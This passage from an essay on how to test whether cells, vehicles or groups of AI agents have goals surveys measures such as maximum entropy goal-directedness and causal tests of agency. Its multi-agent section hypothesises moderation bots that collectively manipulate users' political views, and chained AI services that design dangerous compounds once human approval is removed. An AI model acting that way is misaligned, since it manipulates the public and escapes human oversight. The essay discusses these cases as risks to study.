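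These results support the claim that signals between cells help control cancer. They are weaker evidence that the cells' goals have shrunk, because a biologist could explain them through voltage's effects on cell division and movement, without mentioning goals. The all-or-none response in the pigment cells might come from a chemical signal that reaches them all at once. Levin would reply that the idea of goals led to these experiments, and he and David Resnik judge such ideas by whether they lead to discoveries.

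Bourrat and Barron doubt that tissues and organs can have goals, because most fail their test, which is whether a part can survive elsewhere in its normal environment. A skin graft, for example, dies unless blood vessels supply it. But a tadpole's face can reach its normal arrangement by unusual routes even though it could not live alone. Bourrat and Barron also criticise Levin for often being unclear about whether cells really have goals or only behave as if they do.

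Other critics object to the psychological language. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* reports the complaint that nobody has shown that "learning" or "memory" in organisms without neurons resembles what cognitive scientists study under those names. James DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that applying a psychological idea such as agency to all of life risks implying that every organism has some hidden self-awareness. This objection doesn't apply to the two thermostats, because sharing a signal widens what they regulate without making either aware of anything.

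### When AI agents form a group

AI agents can share information more easily than cells or people, and developers can copy them at will. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "emergent agency" for capabilities or goals that a group has but none of its members has alone. Their standard example is a termite colony. Saying that the colony has the goal of building a mound helps to predict what it will do, but it makes little sense to say this of a single termite. Like Dennett, they think we should attribute goals to a system when this makes its behaviour easier to predict.

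A dangerous capability could emerge from a combination of narrow systems. For example, one system might plan chemical research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third synthesise them. Joined in a loop, the three could test and improve new compounds, and perhaps design dangerous ones that none of them could have designed alone.

A hypothetical example of an emergent goal involves moderation bots on a social network. Each bot works only to increase engagement or remove unpopular content, but together they gradually shift users' political views. That shift would be serious, but it might be only a side effect. The case for calling it a goal would be stronger if a news event pushed users' views back and the bots changed their behaviour to restore the shift.

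Hammond and colleagues had little evidence of collective agency to draw on when they wrote in February 2025. They cite a 2014 experiment in which simple robots, modelled on termites, built large structures without central control. They knew of no case among advanced AI agents and called their discussion "quite speculative".

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not be an agent with its own goals. He expected developers to build many services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, within a limited budget and time. Even developing new services could be divided among services that propose designs, train systems and test them. Together, the services could do almost anything people asked, but people would still choose the goals, and no service would need a long-term plan for the world.

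Drexler is right that a wide range of abilities does not amount to a goal. A city's businesses can supply nearly anything, but that doesn't give the city a goal. As the chemistry example shows, his proposal depends on whether a person approves each step. If a chemist has to approve each new compound, the chemist's goal guides the work. If each result automatically starts the next experiment, the combined system can keep pursuing a target after setbacks, even though every service in it is limited. Developers have an incentive to remove the chemist, because the system runs faster without one.

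### Testing a group for coordination

A group of agents may seem coordinated only because its members are responding to the same information. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tried to measure coordination that shared information doesn't explain, using groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know the size of their group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

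If all ten agents respond in the same way, they tend to overshoot in one direction and then the other. Ten identical guesses also always add up to a multiple of ten, so the agents may never reach 253 unless some of them behave differently from others.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails at random, except that they always match in odd rounds and differ in even ones. One agent's choice by itself gives no clue to whether the two will match in the next round, but the two choices together predict it perfectly. One of Riedl's measures compares how well a feature $V$ of the whole group predicts itself one round later with how well the individual agents' states $X_k$ predict it:

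$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

Here $I$ is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. If $V$ is whether the choices match, the score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If both agents instead switch between heads and tails together, and $V$ is the number of heads, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, because either agent's choice is enough to predict the result. In the guessing game, $V$ is the difference between the group's total and the target.

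Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The first gave the agents only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. The third also told agents to "think about what other agents might do". After correction for bias, the typical score was above zero in all three, though only just significantly in the third ($p = 0.02$). About 3.5% of individual groups had a significant score, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Combining the groups gave a highly significant result, so the evidence supports a slight tendency across many groups rather than clear coordination in any one.

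Another measure was how well the current guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error. Only the groups that received the extra instruction scored clearly above zero ($p \approx 3\times10^{-14}$). Agents in these groups also took on more distinct and stable roles. But three agents' guesses usually predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, which suggests that the agents were mostly aligning with the group's feedback rather than forming complex patterns of cooperation.

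The instruction made the groups more orderly, but they didn't succeed significantly more often. Across all conditions, neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better ($p = 0.014$), as one would expect if a team needs different roles as well as a common aim. Three other models gave similar evidence of synergy, though one of them, Qwen3, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about the feedback. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, mostly kept overshooting. These results all come from one game, and Riedl says other tasks are needed.

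In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) draw on the same experiment to propose a general standard, under which a system's behaviour would count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about results that matter for its task. This standard would make claims about AI teams easier to test, but researchers disagree about how to separate synergy from redundancy, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that no single method suits every case.

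Synergy is also different from having a goal. The two agents that alternately match and differ have a full bit of synergy but aren't trying to achieve anything. Rowers who pull in perfect unison might score negatively on Riedl's measure but could still row to the island they all want to reach.

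## How can one test whether a composite system has a goal?

Synergy can't show that a group has a goal. Finding a quantity that the group's behaviour maximises isn't enough either, because almost any behaviour maximises some function. If a vehicle drives in circles until its battery runs out, it maximises a function that is 1 for that path and 0 for every other. But we chose the function after seeing the path, so it doesn't predict what the vehicle would do from a different starting point. A useful claim about a system's goal has to predict something better than rival descriptions do.

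A system that appears to pursue one goal may be pursuing another. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes simulated agents that seek food without any reward for eating. They maximise the variety of their future actions and paths, and seek food only because it gives them the energy to keep moving. An observer could easily mistake them for agents that eat for its own sake. One could tell the two apart by keeping their energy permanently full. Agents with a reward for food should carry on eating, while agents that seek variety would have no special reason to visit the food.

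### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

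*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions of three systems. Physics describes a falling stone better than a goal does, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third system is a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The network only reacts to the board and picks moves without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is still a much shorter description of it than the huge list of weights that a mechanical description would need.

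The last example shows why the intentional stance suits composite systems. A description of every part gets longer as the number of parts grows, but a description of the goal may not.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. A device description gives a system's output directly from its inputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both kinds of description are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

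$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agent descriptions, and $M_d$ is the same average for devices. The averages penalise flexibility, since a set of descriptions that could fit almost any path gives little probability to each one.

One test of the method used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move from its last move and whatever was directly in front of it, which allows more than $10^{14}$ rules. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and could make mistakes. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

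| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path is about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. Even the inefficient path counts as an agent's, because reaching the balloon by accident was unlikely. The random path narrowly counts as a device's, though neither kind of description predicts it well.

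The result depends on which descriptions the observer includes. If devices can follow any computer program, one of them will calculate the shortest route to a balloon and take it. The agent description can then be better only by a limited amount, roughly the length of the route-planning program. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for long running times as well as for length.

Braitenberg's light-seeking vehicle shows another limit. It has only two wires, so a description of its mechanism is about as short as any statement of its goal. The calculation tests whether describing a system by its goal is shorter, and a simple system can fail that test even though it reliably finds the light.

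### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. They don't assume that the system is good at achieving the goal. For each level of average success, they take the policy that achieves this level while being as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing else about the system. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

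$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\ln \hat\pi(D \mid x_D) - \ln \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right].$$

Here $U$ is the proposed goal, $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $\Pi_U$ is the set of maximally random policies for that goal. Each choice $D$ has $n_D$ options, and $x_D$ is the information available when the system makes it. The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms.

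Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on a vehicle's left or right, and the vehicle turns towards it 90% of the time. Turning towards the lamp counts as 1 and turning away as −1. The maximally random policies then turn towards it with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger preference for the light. The policy that best predicts this vehicle has $\beta = \ln 3$, which makes $p$ 0.9. Its average log probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats, which is also ln 2 minus the entropy of the vehicle's choice.

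| Turns towards the lamp | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A vehicle that always drives away from the lamp gets the same score as one that always drives toward it, because neither pattern is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score can be made negative for systems that do worse than chance.

The score also falls when a goal is easy to reach, because success is then weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. When the area grew from one square to four, the best policy's score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. Its score for whichever goal fitted best stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares.

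### What the score leaves out

The score depends only on what a system does. A vehicle with crossed wires and a slightly faulty motor, a vehicle that plans with a map, and a toy car steered by a child would all score 0.37 if they turned towards the lamp 90% of the time. Yet the first has no representation of where the lamp is, the second has its own, and the third relies on the child's.

The score can't reliably separate a goal from a step toward it either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a target only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. A thermostat affects its next reading only through the room's temperature, so in normal use it scores at least as high for the temperature as for the reading. Yet changing the sensor and the room separately shows that the thermostat regulates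 the reading.

MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the result depends on which variables the researcher measures. Any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score for its own actions, so scoring a language model for the text it writes would be uninformative. A system may also score low because nobody measured what it was pursuing. The score applies only to the conditions in which the researcher observed the system, and the system may behave differently elsewhere.

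A system can have a goal and still perform poorly because it is incapable of reaching it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore begins by testing the agent's capabilities, then changes its environment to see whether its behaviour still fits the goal. It also examines the model's internal activity for beliefs about the environment and multi-step plans, and checks whether the agent's actions make sense given those beliefs and plans. This could distinguish the vehicle with a map from the one with crossed wires, if researchers interpret the internal activity correctly.

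### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose the causal criterion that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

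In their main example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these probabilities swap. If the mouse's goal is the cheese, it should then choose left once it has had enough trials to learn about the change.

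The experimenter can also test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake by delivering cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse goes. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Braitenberg's crossed vehicle fails this test. If an engineer swaps the motors so that each drives the opposite wheel, the vehicle turns away from the lamp and never corrects itself. Yet before the swap it had the highest possible score, 0.69. The score measures how well a goal predicts present behaviour, while the causal criterion tests whether the behaviour depends on its consequences. In this, the criterion resembles Dickinson's second test for rats, which checks whether an animal adjusts when a reward depends on a different action.

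Kenton and colleagues do not count ordinary thermostats, or most AI systems whose training has finished, as agents. A software agent that looks up the new name of a tool is an exception, since it can adapt to some changes while its weights stay fixed. But Kenton and colleagues do count a thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. In the same way, they count the process that trains an AI system as part of an agent, even if the trained system would not adapt by itself.

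The criterion gives similar results for the organoids that balanced a pole. If an experimenter reversed the force on the cart, the organoid's existing responses would push the pole over. The training algorithm might then find stimulation that corrected this, so the organoid and algorithm together might pass a test that the organoid alone would fail.

### Where to draw the boundary

The choice of boundary also affects the score. In a simplified version of Braitenberg's vehicle, each wheel runs either fast or slow. Turning towards the lamp is worth 1, going straight 0, and turning away −1. We can treat the right wheel unit as the only part that makes a choice and the rest of the vehicle as its environment.

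With crossed wires and the lamp on the left, the right wheel unit gets a strong signal and runs fast while the left wheel runs slow, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp. If the right wheel also ran slow, the vehicle would go straight. When the lamp is on the right, the left wheel runs fast, and the right wheel unit does best by following its weak signal and running slow. The right wheel unit therefore always makes the best choice for reaching the lamp, and it gets the highest possible score for a choice between two options. With uncrossed wires, the same unit following the same rule always makes the worst choice. The table uses the version of the score that is negative when a unit does worse than chance.

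| Part that makes the choices | Crossed wires | Uncrossed wires |
|---|---|---|
| Right wheel unit | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Both wheel units | 1.39 | −1.39 |

By this measure, a wheel unit that only matches its speed to a signal has the goal of reaching the lamp. But rewiring the vehicle changes the sign of the unit's score, so the score depends on the unit's place in the vehicle as much as on the unit itself. The pair of units scores higher only because it makes two choices instead of one, so a higher score for the whole than for a part doesn't by itself show that the whole is more goal-directed.

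Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the parts and the whole have different goals. A common design for reinforcement learning has two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic's objective is to predict the reward for each action accurately, and the actor's is to choose the action with the highest prediction. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 3, and the actor has learned to choose B. If B stops giving a reward, the critic lowers its prediction for B to 0, and the actor switches to A. If an engineer had frozen the critic's predictions, the actor would have kept choosing B.

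A researcher who models each part separately finds two agents, neither of which has the objective of earning reward, while one who models them as a single unit finds one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. But a researcher who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Their method also counts a person and a robot as one agent if they share a goal, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake and hope to correct.

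*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) argues that whether a system has a goal depends on where its boundary is drawn. It defines goal-directed behaviour as many starting points leading to few end points. One example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. If there are 100 molecules, they can start in any of $2^{100}$ arrangements between the two chambers, but they all end up on the left, so the gas alone looks as if its goal is to shrink. But the demon's memory now holds the 100 bits of information about where the molecules started. The gas and demon together therefore reach a different end state from each starting arrangement, so the combined system has no goal.

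This definition is too broad, because it also covers the marble in a bowl. But Samengo adds that some boundaries give better predictions than others. If the demon sometimes stops working, anyone who attributes the goal to the gas will make wrong predictions at those times. An experimenter could also replace the gas and find that the new gas still collects on the left, or replace the demon with one that prefers the right and find that the result changes. The results of such experiments don't depend on where the observer chooses to draw the boundary.

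### Are goals in the eye of the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They point out that in a grid without cheese, a mouse searching for cheese may behave just like one wandering at random. They also question how to specify a goal, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just the protein in it, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a certain margin. When two mice compete, the best move for each depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Looking inside a system doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers train their detectors on examples that somebody has already classified as goal-directed.

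The missing cheese is the weakest of these objections, because it shows only that one grid provides no evidence, and an experimenter can put the mouse in another. Experiments can also answer some questions about the exact goal. If the mouse ignores cheese without protein, its goal isn't just any cheese. Other questions may have no answer, because nothing in the mouse's brain or behaviour distinguishes between the possibilities. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a measurement depends on the researcher's choice of variables, but that doesn't make its result a matter of opinion. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people who use the same frame agree on it. The comparison is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has such rules for goals.

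Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, want to make agency a property of the system itself. Brett Kagan also led the DishBrain experiment. They argue that behaviour can mislead, since the best poker player may lose through bad luck, and they classify systems by how they process information:

- A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory.
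- A Class II system has a memory, but a fixed rule determines how it responds.
- A Class III system changes its own rule as a result of its activity.

If $I_t$ is the input, $R_t$ the response and $\mathcal{T}_t$ the current rule, a Class III system without noise follows

$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t], \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ determines how the rule changes. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that all of them are. They illustrate the difference with simulations of a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages. Under a repeating input, a graph of current against voltage kept retracing the same loop. When they added a mechanism that adjusted the component's sensitivity to its recent activity, the loop gradually shifted.

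This necessary condition is easy to meet, because it requires the rule to change but doesn't require the change to help the system achieve anything. Kagan and colleagues list Oja's rule among their Class III examples, so a single model neuron that only tracks the variation in its inputs would qualify.

This classification also depends on how the observer describes the system. If we count the current rule $\mathcal{T}_t$ as part of the system's memory, then $\mathcal{G}$ is a fixed rule that updates this memory, and the same system belongs to Class II. McCulloch and Pitts made a similar point when they replaced a network that learns with one whose connections never change. MacDermott and colleagues raise the same objection to Kenton and colleagues' method, which can find an agent in one version of a causal model and none in an equivalent version, depending on which variables the researcher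 labels as mechanisms. All these methods require the researcher to specify what can change. I think the best response is to state those choices and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable ones.

### The same parts with different connections

An experiment can show whether a goal depends on how a system's parts are connected by keeping the parts the same and changing only their connections or feedback. Braitenberg's vehicle would work for this if it had one more component, a switch that swaps the wires between the sensors and the wheels whenever the light has been getting dimmer for some time. The delay must be long enough for a correctly wired vehicle to turn round. Each trial starts with crossed wires and ends when the vehicle touches the lamp or time runs out. If the switch works as intended, the results should be:

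| Change | Without the switch | With the switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches the lamp | Reaches the lamp |
| Swap the motors | Flees | Flees, then returns to the lamp |
| Swap the motors and send the switch a recording from a successful trial | Flees | Flees |
| Reverse the signal to the switch | Not applicable | Approaches, then flees |

In the second row, the vehicle with the switch passes Kenton and colleagues' test, although its wheel units are unchanged. The third row shows that the switch needs feedback from the vehicle's own movements. The recording contains a normal signal of increasing brightness, but the signal no longer depends on what the vehicle does, so the switch never corrects the wiring. In the last row, the switch swaps the wires when the light gets brighter, and the vehicle now seeks darkness with the same parts. It would be a Class III system whether it sought light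 or darkness, so its class doesn't reveal its goal.

Experimenters should test every component with the same inputs before and after each trial, to make sure that only the connections have changed. They should form a hypothesis about the goal from some trials and test it on others, so that they don't invent a goal to fit the results. Random rewiring with the same number of connections would show whether a particular arrangement matters or whether any disruption has the same effect.

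This is hard to test in living neurons because their synapses change during the experiment. It is easier in a software agent because developers can keep the language model's weights fixed. They could give one group of agents real test results and another group results recorded from a different session. If the agents' ability to repair software depends on feedback, the second group should be much worse at recovering from a wrong correction, even though both groups use the same model.

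The same method can reveal a goal that belongs to one part. Replacing the chess-playing robot's camera with another of equal quality shouldn't change what the robot tries to achieve, but replacing its chess engine with one designed to lose would make the whole robot play to lose.
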